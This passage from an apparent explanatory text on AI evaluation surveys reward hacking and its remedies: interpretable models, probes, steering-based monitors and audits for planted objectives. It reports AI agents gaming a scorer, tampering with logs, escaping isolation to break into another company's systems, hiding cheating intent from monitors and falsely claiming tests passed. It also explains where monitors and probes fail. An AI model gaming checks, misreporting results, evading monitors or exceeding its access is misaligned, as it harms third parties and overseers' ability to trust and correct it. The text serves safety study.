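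Whether these shortcuts are failures depends on what the answer is for. A user who only needs the six primes has them and can check them by multiplication, but anyone who uses the score to predict how a model will handle a problem without a checkable answer will overestimate the model.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents gaming an evaluation caused damage outside the company that ran it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations of several models with reduced safeguards. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of skill in exploiting software flaws. They were supposed to work in isolation, but they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that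 hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI attributes the incident mainly to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

In one of the first accounts, Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI then invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the three worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

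Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept their cheats, partly by attempting to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that the agents posted over 70,000 messages to one another on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

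If the agents were only seeking answers, OpenAI could have removed the incentive by storing the answers more securely. But agents trying to find out what the scorer will accept have a reason to investigate any system that might contain that information. Both accounts infer the agents' aims from what they wrote and did, and the written record is imperfect evidence because 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed.

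Rogero, citing a talk by OpenAI staff, reports that models had exploited an internal software system for more than two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. OpenAI withdrew the models' access, repaired the flaws and continued training, but within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

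Laboratory studies usually plant an easily found loophole and record whether a model uses it. The July incident adds evidence that models may pursue a score even when nobody has planted a loophole, over several days, in large numbers and while harming a third party. If the runs were purely evaluations, as OpenAI describes them, their scores did not change the models, so the tendency must have come from earlier training.

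The incident does not show how often such behaviour occurs, and its circumstances were unusual. The task called for hacking, so the agents did not have to move from ordinary work to break-ins, and OpenAI had reduced the safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails in OpenAI's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. The outside investigation does not settle that claim. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

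### Whether learned gaming spreads

If earlier training did produce the tendency, a model that learns to cheat in one place should also cheat elsewhere. Beigi and colleagues found that understanding exploits correlates with wider misalignment, but experiments that train a model to cheat give stronger evidence of causation. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on many examples of harmless, low-stakes reward hacks. According to Thaman's summary, the models then hacked rewards in new settings and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ones.

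Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning in November 2025. According to Rogero, models that learned to hack their rewards became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have thought the problem was solved.

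Another Anthropic experiment from August 2026 more closely resembles the July incident at OpenAI. According to Exame (2026), the company trained a model in programming environments with known loopholes, and the model learned to exploit them. In simulated cybersecurity evaluations, it also escaped from an isolated area and tried to obtain credentials. This result makes it more plausible that training on flawed tests contributed to the OpenAI incident, but it does not show that ordinary agents behave this way, because Anthropic designed the experiment to produce and study such behaviour.

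Model families differ in how readily they extend learned reward hacking to other problems. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* used about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After learning to hack some coding problems, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models readily hacked others, but Alibaba's Qwen 3 models did so much less. A result for one family is therefore weak evidence about another.

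Reward hacking can also pass from one agent to another without training the second agent. Hu and colleagues trained small open models until they hacked their coding tests. They then took programs that these models had written and that had passed the flawed test, and gave them to 14 other models as examples to consult on new tasks. The amount of copying varied widely. The table shows the percentage of new programs that were confirmed hacks when the examples came from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

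| Model that saw the examples | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1 | 76.5 |

Examples from a different source model, which used a cruder trick, spread much less. Hu and colleagues suggest that the first trick looked like ordinary test equipment, while the cruder one had no visible connection with the task. They also passed work along chains of agents in which only the first agent saw programs from the original source. On hard tasks, the hacks sometimes persisted beyond the first agent, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro one hack became more common while the written justifications for it grew more persuasive. On the full set of tasks, honest solutions generally diluted the hacks.

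These results are another reason to be cautious about rankings. A tracker tests a model in the tracker's own scenarios, but a company may use the same model to extend code that another agent wrote. If the bed scheduler's programmers used a second agent to improve its software, that agent's behaviour would depend partly on the tricks already in the code.

### Repairing the tests

The most direct remedy is to close the loopholes. Thaman protected the files that affected scoring, restricted what the models could read, checked each step and varied the intermediate results. Averaged over all models, exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the share of completed tasks barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The models' individual exploit rates average 4.6%, so the 6.5% probably covers a different mix of runs. Protecting the scoring files alone reduced exploits the most, by 41.5%, followed by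 restricting read access, by 36.9%.

BenchJack can also repair the flaws it finds by alternating between attack and correction. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, this cut the share of hackable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%. Two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks left after three rounds. These results cover only the exploits BenchJack could find, and a more capable agent might find others.

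Closing some loopholes can also lead a model to try others. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of three exploits, the model moved to the third. Rogero describes how developers of a Qwen model blocked certain commands that gave access to known solutions, and the agents then tried other commands to get round the block. Known loopholes are still worth closing, since Thaman's repairs barely reduced the number of tasks completed, but developers who repair a test should check it again for cheating, including by different methods.

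Where a test remains weak, a reviewer can check the work before it is used. Hu and colleagues had either the coding agent itself or a separate agent review each program. Both kinds of review let fewer hacks through, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 programs are hacks and the rest are genuine solutions. A reviewer that catches 90% of the hacks and wrongly rejects 10% of the genuine solutions would stop 45 hacks and reject 95 genuine solutions.

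### Penalising what a monitor detects

Developers can also subtract reward whenever they detect cheating, but the effect depends on what the detector reads. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that a language model could effectively flag cheating by reading another model's reasoning traces, which often openly stated the plan to cheat. When OpenAI penalised traces that revealed such plans during training, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model learned to hide its intent. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong training pressure on the traces.

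Thaman reports that, among models with visible traces, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale. If a developer penalises only these exploits, the other 28% keep their full reward, and training favours them. Penalising actions, such as a change to a protected file, avoids this effect on traces but still rewards any exploit the detector misses. Rogero cites work by the Qwen team in which monitoring and penalising particular patterns of activity reduced hacking but did not eliminate it.

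Some reasoning traces conceal cheating even without such a penalty. Hu and colleagues used a model to judge the reasoning that accompanied confirmed hacks. It judged that the reasoning omitted the hack or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for a Llama and a Gemma model. Training had rewarded these models for the format of their reasoning but not for concealment.

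METR found the visible misconduct of GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring, because OpenAI had refrained from training against the traces and its monitoring had found and reported incidents. METR added that it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model could have learned to evade detection. A developer cannot tell from a falling rate of detected cheating alone whether models are cheating less or hiding it better.

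### Limiting optimisation

If the reward is flawed, a developer can train the model less on it. The evidence that this helps is mostly indirect. In the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, stopping before the true score collapsed would have preserved most of the benefit. The team could tell when the true score peaked only because it had a complete set of tests that training did not use. A developer with such a set could often use it as the reward instead.

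Rogero also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, studied what o3 did when it believed that human instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. It favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. This suggests that the amount of training affects reward hacking, apart from any single loophole.

Less training also makes a model less capable. In Thaman's comparison, DeepSeek-R1-Zero completed 81.2% of tasks and DeepSeek-V3 77.8%. This 3.4-point gain is small compared with the 13.3-point increase in exploits, but developers might value reinforcement learning much more for difficult problems. Some recent models have low exploit rates despite extensive training, which suggests that the quality of the rewards matters as well as the amount of optimisation.

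### Changing the instructions

Telling a model not to cheat is easy, but the measured benefit is uneven. Rogero reproduces a test from METR's 2025 work in which a model hacked its reward in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%. When asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, the model hacked its reward in 95% of attempts. If each figure rests on about 20 attempts, as the round percentages suggest, these differences could easily be chance. Still, none of the instructions came close to solving the problem in this test.

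Hu and colleagues tested instructions that described three ways of fooling the test program and stayed in place throughout training. The five versions ranged from requesting these tricks to prohibiting them. Prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking but did not prevent it in any of the four models, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Under instructions against hacking, the models often hid or disguised in their reasoning what their programs did. When questioned, one model still identified the tricks as reward hacks, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking. Models also learn the tricks from a prohibition that spells them out, so a vaguer one might have worked better or worse.

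An instruction can be more effective when it lets the model abstain. Ren and colleagues told models to avoid shortcuts and to abstain if they could not derive an answer. On a difficult set of mathematics problems, the share of correct answers fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and models abstained on 27.3% of questions, up from none. The share of answers that were both correct and free of shortcuts fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%, a loss of about one in seven. The strict instructions in Countdown-Code, which did not offer the option to abstain, caused a far larger loss.

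Inoculation prompting means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Cheating then counts as following instructions, so training should not teach the model that it is disobeying. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, this reduced the spread from reward hacking to deception and sabotage. The method does not aim to stop the hacking itself, which remains visible, so developers can see where their tests are weak. Rogero notes that researchers do not have a good understanding of why it works, that later work has found gaps in it, and that Anthropic recommends it only alongside other defences.

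## Models that people can read directly

Tests and monitors judge a model by its behaviour. If a model is small enough, people can also read what it has learned.

A readable model usually has few inputs, combines them through explicit rules or by adding separate terms, and uses units its readers know, such as years of age or degrees of fever. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no single definition of readability suits every field. For tables of data, she often finds it useful to count the model's parts, because people can keep only about seven items in mind at once. An opaque model is one that people cannot read because it is too complicated or its owner keeps it secret.

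One of Rudin's examples predicts whether someone in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years. An algorithm called CORELS learned the whole model from data:

1. Predict an arrest for a man aged 18 to 20.
2. Otherwise, predict one for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences.
3. Otherwise, predict one for anyone with more than three earlier offences.
4. Predict no arrest for everyone else.

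Anyone can see that this list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 30-year-old with three offences, and can ask whether that is acceptable. CORELS looks for the list that minimises:

*share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules*

If *λ* is 0.01, a new rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point. This keeps the list short but makes it hard to add rules for rare groups. If dialysis patients make up 1% of a hospital's admissions, a rule for them would have to correct a mistake about every one of them.

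Another of Rudin's examples is a points score with five lines, all about age and earlier arrests. It adds a point for people released between 18 and 24, for instance, and subtracts one for people released at 40 or later. A total of −1 means an 11.9% risk of arrest within three years, 0 means 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

### The asthma rule

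*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. AUC, also called AUROC, here measures how well a model ranks patients who died above those who survived.

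A less accurate system, which learned explicit rules, exposed a misleading correlation. One of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Every recorded death and survival was correct, and pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home, without the care that made them appear safe.

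The researchers reasoned that the networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, but not what other faults the networks might contain. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that anyone could change.

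An accuracy test would not have caught the fault, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of asthma patients die when they go straight to intensive care, and 20% would die if they were sent home. The test records would show the 5% death rate, so a model that predicts 20% would look badly wrong. Repairing the fault therefore lowers the test score. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) adds that the unrepaired model is good enough for a health insurer, which only needs to know what happens to patients under the usual care.

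Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and trained an additive model on it. The model computes a patient's risk score as a baseline plus one term for each input and one for each of ten pairs of inputs:

*score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …*

*probability of death = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))*

Each single-input term is drawn as a curve, and each pair as a coloured map. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, which would raise that risk to at least 23%. The team compared this model with others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger set of records for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

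| Model | Readable | AUC, pneumonia | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive, single inputs only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive, with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission. The old neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same pneumonia data, so it was about as accurate as the additive model.

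The asthma fault appeared again as a graph that sloped the wrong way. An expert can delete the term that such a graph shows, or redraw the graph. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower predictions overall. But the model then treats asthma patients as average, when their risk without hospital care is much higher. To redraw the graph, the expert has to estimate that risk from medical knowledge, because the records contain too little about what happens without that care. The model may also have learned part of the pattern through a related input, such as wheezing, and changing the asthma term would not correct that part.

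The graphs also suggested that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were protective, probably for similar reasons. Nobody had noticed the chest-pain pattern in the 1990s, because the rule-based system had learned no rule about it. According to AAAS's conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the neural network had probably learned the pattern too. The heart-rate graph was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that the dataset had no recorded rates in that range, apparently because staff had entered all normal rates as zero.

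An additive model can also grow too large to read. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and examined only the six terms that contributed most to each one's risk. In 2013, MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* asked whether a system of 100,000 logical rules is still transparent, and how much depends on the software people use to inspect it. The curves can mislead too. The pneumonia model's predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether retirement, different treatment or chance was responsible. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, note that estimating the uncertainty of such curves normally takes heavy computation, which makes it hard to know which inputs matter. They propose a faster method.

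### The dispute over accuracy

Rudin reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on properly prepared tables whose columns have a clear meaning. At least for such data, she rejects many researchers' assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model and then explain it, but readable models predicted just as well.

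Rudin also compares the short arrest list with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, yet the two had similar error rates in Broward County. This comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it is opaque mainly because it is secret. Short models still have a practical advantage, because they leave fewer chances for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain an error, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

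Many different models often predict almost equally well. Rudin's theoretical argument is that if this set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a readable one that people can choose, although finding it can take a great deal of computation. D'Amour and colleagues saw a danger in having so many similarly accurate models, because training picks one of them arbitrarily.

There is also evidence for a trade-off between readability and accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were less accurate than opaque ones, but only to a limited extent. It also describes a study of policy decisions that found no direct trade-off.

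How closely a readable model matches an opaque one depends on which readable model is used. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight. The better of logistic regression and a single decision tree came within 0.03 of XGBoost, a strong opaque method built from many trees, on three datasets, but fell behind by 0.10 and 0.19 on two others. The paper's own method, a neural network designed to be interpretable, was within 0.02 of XGBoost on six datasets and 0.06 behind on the seventh. However, its developers ran the test themselves, and the network may be harder to follow than a model made of four rules.

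Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models like the one for pneumonia, were the best at predicting quantities and slightly better than the others at predicting categories. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues did not test opaque models, so their results help a developer choose among readable methods but do not show whether readable models are less accurate than opaque ones. They cite an earlier comparison of additive models as strong evidence that readability does not reduce accuracy. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) also reports that explainable boosting machines are competitive with XGBoost, based on a benchmark in the documentation of the software that implements them.

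Opaque methods have since improved. TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance to make predictions from tables. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), it scored 0.854 on average over 49 datasets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) found that a newer version, TabPFN-3, beat CatBoost, another strong tree method, on 13 of 14 datasets about loan defaults. These comparisons are between opaque models, but they mean that a readable model that performs as well as XGBoost may now be slightly worse than the best model available.

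Additive models have a known weakness that could produce such a gap. Two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together, and a sum of separate terms cannot express this exactly. A term for the pair solves this, but a danger that arises only when three drugs are combined needs a term for all three. *Compositional Function Networks* (2025) makes this criticism and proposes a more flexible readable model.

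The argument that readable models are less accurate is stronger for images. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains with images. She points to networks that compare parts of a picture with typical parts learned in training, such as the head or throat of a sparrow, and add up the similarities. These have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. People can read the final step, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar.

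The same difficulty applies to language and to much of control. The meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and no existing points score can write a discharge letter. A heating controller with four inputs in known units can be readable, but a car that steers by camera takes pixels as its input. To understand systems that work with language or camera images, people need methods for studying networks too large to read.

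For a table of patient records, the hospital can train both kinds of model and measure how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the readable one. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. A small lead for the opaque model would still need scrutiny, because patterns like the one about asthma raise a model's score on past records. In Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions significantly.

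### Explanations added afterwards

Many developers keep an opaque model and add an explanation of its outputs. The explanation is often a simpler model that imitates the original, either for all cases or only for cases similar to the one being explained. Rudin objects that the imitation must sometimes be wrong, because a perfect one could replace the original. If it agrees with the original for 90% of patients, it misdescribes how the original treats the other 10%, and staff cannot tell which patients those are.

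An imitation can match nearly all of a model's predictions and still rely on different information. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race. An imitation that uses race could reproduce most of the model's predictions, and would wrongly suggest that the model uses race too. Rudin believes the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in its analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica built a simple model of the tool's scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin's objection shows that an imitation cannot establish what COMPAS computes, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair.

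A saliency map, a common explanation for image models, highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output. In one of Rudin's examples, a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute". The maps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not how it used them.

These explanations can still help people find faults. Rudin herself argues that such an explanation would have revealed that an X-ray classifier relied on the word "portable" printed on some scans. People can easily recognise a highlighted word as irrelevant. A highlighted lung is harder to interpret, because the network could have found either the disease or some meaningless feature of the image.

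### What readers do with a clear model

A readable model reduces harm only if people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four pre-registered experiments with 3,800 online participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some were given a model with two inputs, bathrooms and floor area, and others one with eight. Half of each group could see how much each input added to the price, and the other half saw only the prediction. The models' predictions were practically identical, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

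In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. They did not follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the opaque eight-input model followed theirs, although nearly everyone would have done better on ordinary apartments by copying the model. The clear eight-input model was the hardest to predict, perhaps because it presented too many numbers.

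The first experiment tested error detection with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see that figure corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model's price, so the effect may appear only with larger mistakes.

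Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This is only suggestive, because the order of the apartments and other details had also changed. The fourth experiment tested the explanation more directly, and the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that an apartment was unusual.

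Later work on written explanations suggests the same. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that explanations supporting an AI system's answer make people rely on it too much, because they believe plausible text without checking it closely. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance, meaning following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore seem to have helped mainly by persuading people to accept good advice, which improves decisions on average but does little to prevent the errors that cause harm.

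These results do not contradict the pneumonia case, because the readers had different tasks. The medical researchers examined the model before anyone used it, and they knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The participants in the apartment experiments were members of the public judging one apartment after another. Doctors might do better, but a doctor on a busy ward has little time to study a graph for each patient.

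In Guide 51's terms, reading a model before launch is part of safe design, while showing its workings to staff during a shift is only information for users. The hospital should therefore have clinicians check every term in its ward-prediction model before launch and give them the authority to change it. During a shift, a short warning that a patient is unusual might help a nurse more than a display of all the terms. The nurse could also write down a preferred ward before seeing the model's choice. Rudin acknowledges that many organisations have no analysts trained to build readable models. A hospital that lacks such analysts, or clinicians with time to check the terms, gains little safety from buying a readable model.

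## Looking inside large neural networks

Nobody can read through an entire language model, but researchers can record everything it computes. The model splits text into tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model's state at that token is a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A single activation rarely corresponds to a concept a person could name, so researchers look for patterns across many of them.

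### Probes and features

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from the activations. To build one for cheating, researchers collect texts in which the model cheats and texts in which it does not, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight for each number:

*P(cheating) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))*

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. The product *w · h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Fitting the probe does not change the language model.

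A quicker method is to subtract the average activations on honest texts from the average on cheating texts. Researchers call the difference, *v*, a direction, and use *v · h* to measure how far new activations *h* lie along it.

The other main approach breaks activations into features and needs no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds the activations from a large dictionary of patterns:

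*h ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ*

Each *d* is a fixed pattern, called a feature, each *f* is its strength at this token, and *c* is a constant. A common form of training minimises:

*(error in rebuilding h)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)*

The second term penalises using many features at once, so most strengths are zero at any token. People, or another model, then name each feature by reading the texts where it is strongest.

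Gurnee and colleagues (2026) compare probes with dictionaries of features in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A probe takes little compute, but it measures only the concept a researcher chose. A dictionary of features can reveal something nobody thought to look for, but it takes a lot of compute to train and someone has to interpret every feature.

### From correlation to cause

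A probe can also pick up information that the model encodes but does not use. The bed scheduler's activations might reveal the day of the week even if the day has no effect on its bookings. To find out whether a direction matters, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its behaviour changes:

*h′ = h + α × ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖*

The bars denote the length of a list of numbers, so *α* sets the size of the push relative to the activations. A negative *α* pushes the model away from the pattern. Researchers call this method steering. In ablation, a related test, they remove the part of *h* that lies along *v*.

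Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, used steering to study why models cheat. They suspected that an internal signal that a task is going badly makes cheating more likely. Three open models wrote short stories in which 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. The stories contained no cheating and were meant not to state how the task was going. The researchers computed the steering direction as the difference between the average activations on the two kinds of story.

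The team then gave Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, so that only a cheat could pass. They steered it with several strengths.

| Strength *α* | Runs that cheated (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97 |
| −0.125 | 83 |
| −0.25 | 39 |
| −0.375 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 0 |

On a second task, pushing in the opposite direction raised the model's cheating rate from 41% to 87% of runs. The rate changed steadily in both directions, which is good evidence of a causal effect.

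Some other directions also reduced cheating. At a strength of −0.25, a random direction made no difference, but a direction for desperation lowered cheating to 64%, and one for nostalgia, which should have been irrelevant, lowered it to 83%. Up to a quarter of the 58-point drop may therefore have little to do with failure.

The zero cheating rate in the last row is misleading, and a developer who looked only at that rate would have chosen the worse setting. At −0.5, the model stopped cheating because it no longer detected that its tests had failed. In 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly claimed that they had passed, even straight after a failure message. At −0.25, it still identified the contradiction between the tests and kept trying honest repairs, and its scores on general benchmarks stayed within two percentage points.

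The pushes were also about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues conclude that natural changes in this signal probably account for only part of the cheating.

### Detecting reward hacking as it happens

The same signal can serve as a monitor without any steering. In Qwen, it rose over the ten turns before the first cheat, and the size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. The level of the signal was much less useful, because 73% of the runs without cheating also reached the level at which others cheated. The 0.77 benefits from hindsight, because the researchers aligned the cheating runs at the first cheat, and a live monitor would not know in advance when that would happen.

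Results for the other two models were weaker. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal was high in every failing run, whether or not the model cheated. In Gemma-4-31B, it rose before cheating on the impossible tasks, but steering had no effect on a second benchmark, where the model could copy a competitor's work. The instructions there did not make clear whether copying was allowed, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the signal matters only when a model knowingly breaks a rule.

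Beigi and colleagues looked for more specific signals in the model that had learned to fool its programming tests. They recorded its activations just before it answered three questions about each program: whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what exploits it might contain. From these activations they could predict how well the model would answer, with an AUROC between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three questions, and between 0.81 and 0.86 on types of exploit held out from the analysis. The signals appeared four to seven training steps before the model could answer the questions well, too short a lead to help a developer much.

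Ablating all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points and reduced accuracy on ordinary coding only slightly, from 61% to 59%. It also produced fewer partly correct solutions and more ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues do not present it as a remedy without side effects.

A monitor would be more practical if developers could build it once and use it on later versions of a model. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned copies of each on examples of reward hacking, ordinary instructions, or a mixture. Their monitor combined the two approaches by feeding features from a sparse autoencoder to a probe. It averaged the probe's output over all tokens and monitored layers, and raised an alarm if the average reached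 50%.

The researchers trained the monitor only on the copies trained with no hacking examples and those trained with only hacking examples, then tested it on copies whose training data contained 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. A high F1 score is easy to get when hacks are common. If 80% of answers were hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would score 0.89.

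The probe also learned to tell which copy had produced the activations, which is slightly different from recognising a hack. GPT-4o's judgments, based only on the answers, were treated as correct. The scores therefore measure agreement with a reader of the output and cannot show that the monitor catches hacks such a reader would miss. The monitor's main advantage is that it works while the model is still writing. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so the best time to check depended on the model.

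Most of this work concerns reward hacking. Detectors of out-of-range inputs also use internal features, with the limits described earlier. A suboptimal solution is much harder to find by examining the network's internals, because it is suboptimal only by comparison with a solution that training never reached. If the bed scheduler never learned to use the list of operations, its activations may contain nothing about the better schedule.

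### Why a probe can miss a new kind of failure

A probe is itself a learned model, so it has a training distribution and can fail outside it. Suppose a probe for cheating reads two internal signals. The first is 1 when the model edits a test file, and the second is 1 when the model misreports a result. In every training example of cheating the model did both, and in every honest example it did neither. Training could then produce this probe:

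*P(cheating) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 × editing + 0 × misreporting − 2)))*

The probe gives the known cheats a probability of 88% and honest work 12%. A bed scheduler that enters false bookings misreports a result but edits no test file, so the probe gives it 12% too. A probe with the two weights swapped would have fitted the training examples equally well and caught the false bookings. The examples gave no basis for choosing between the two probes, just as the pictures of stars and moons gave no basis for choosing shape over location.

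This may be why the probe that Wen and colleagues tried failed on faults that arose in training. Beigi and colleagues got encouraging results on held-out exploits, but all their exploits fooled the same kind of test program. Breaking into another company's servers to learn how a scorer works differs from those exploits much more than they differ from one another.

Developers can instead build the direction without any examples of cheating, as Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues did. Their monitor does not need a list of known tricks, but it relies on the assumption that cheating follows from repeated failure, so it would give no warning about a model that takes a shortcut at its first attempt. Further training can also change how a model represents things, so developers have to retest a probe on each new version.

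### Audits for planted objectives

Researchers can plant an objective in a model and ask others to find it, which tests whether such tools help people who do not know what they are looking for. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit supposed biases in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because its training data included claims that reward models favour this. Three of the four auditing teams found the objective.

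Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B in three stages:

1. The model read invented documents that described 52 biases.
2. It trained on pairs of answers, in which the preferred answer exploited more of the biases.
3. It trained to hide the objective from an automated interrogator.

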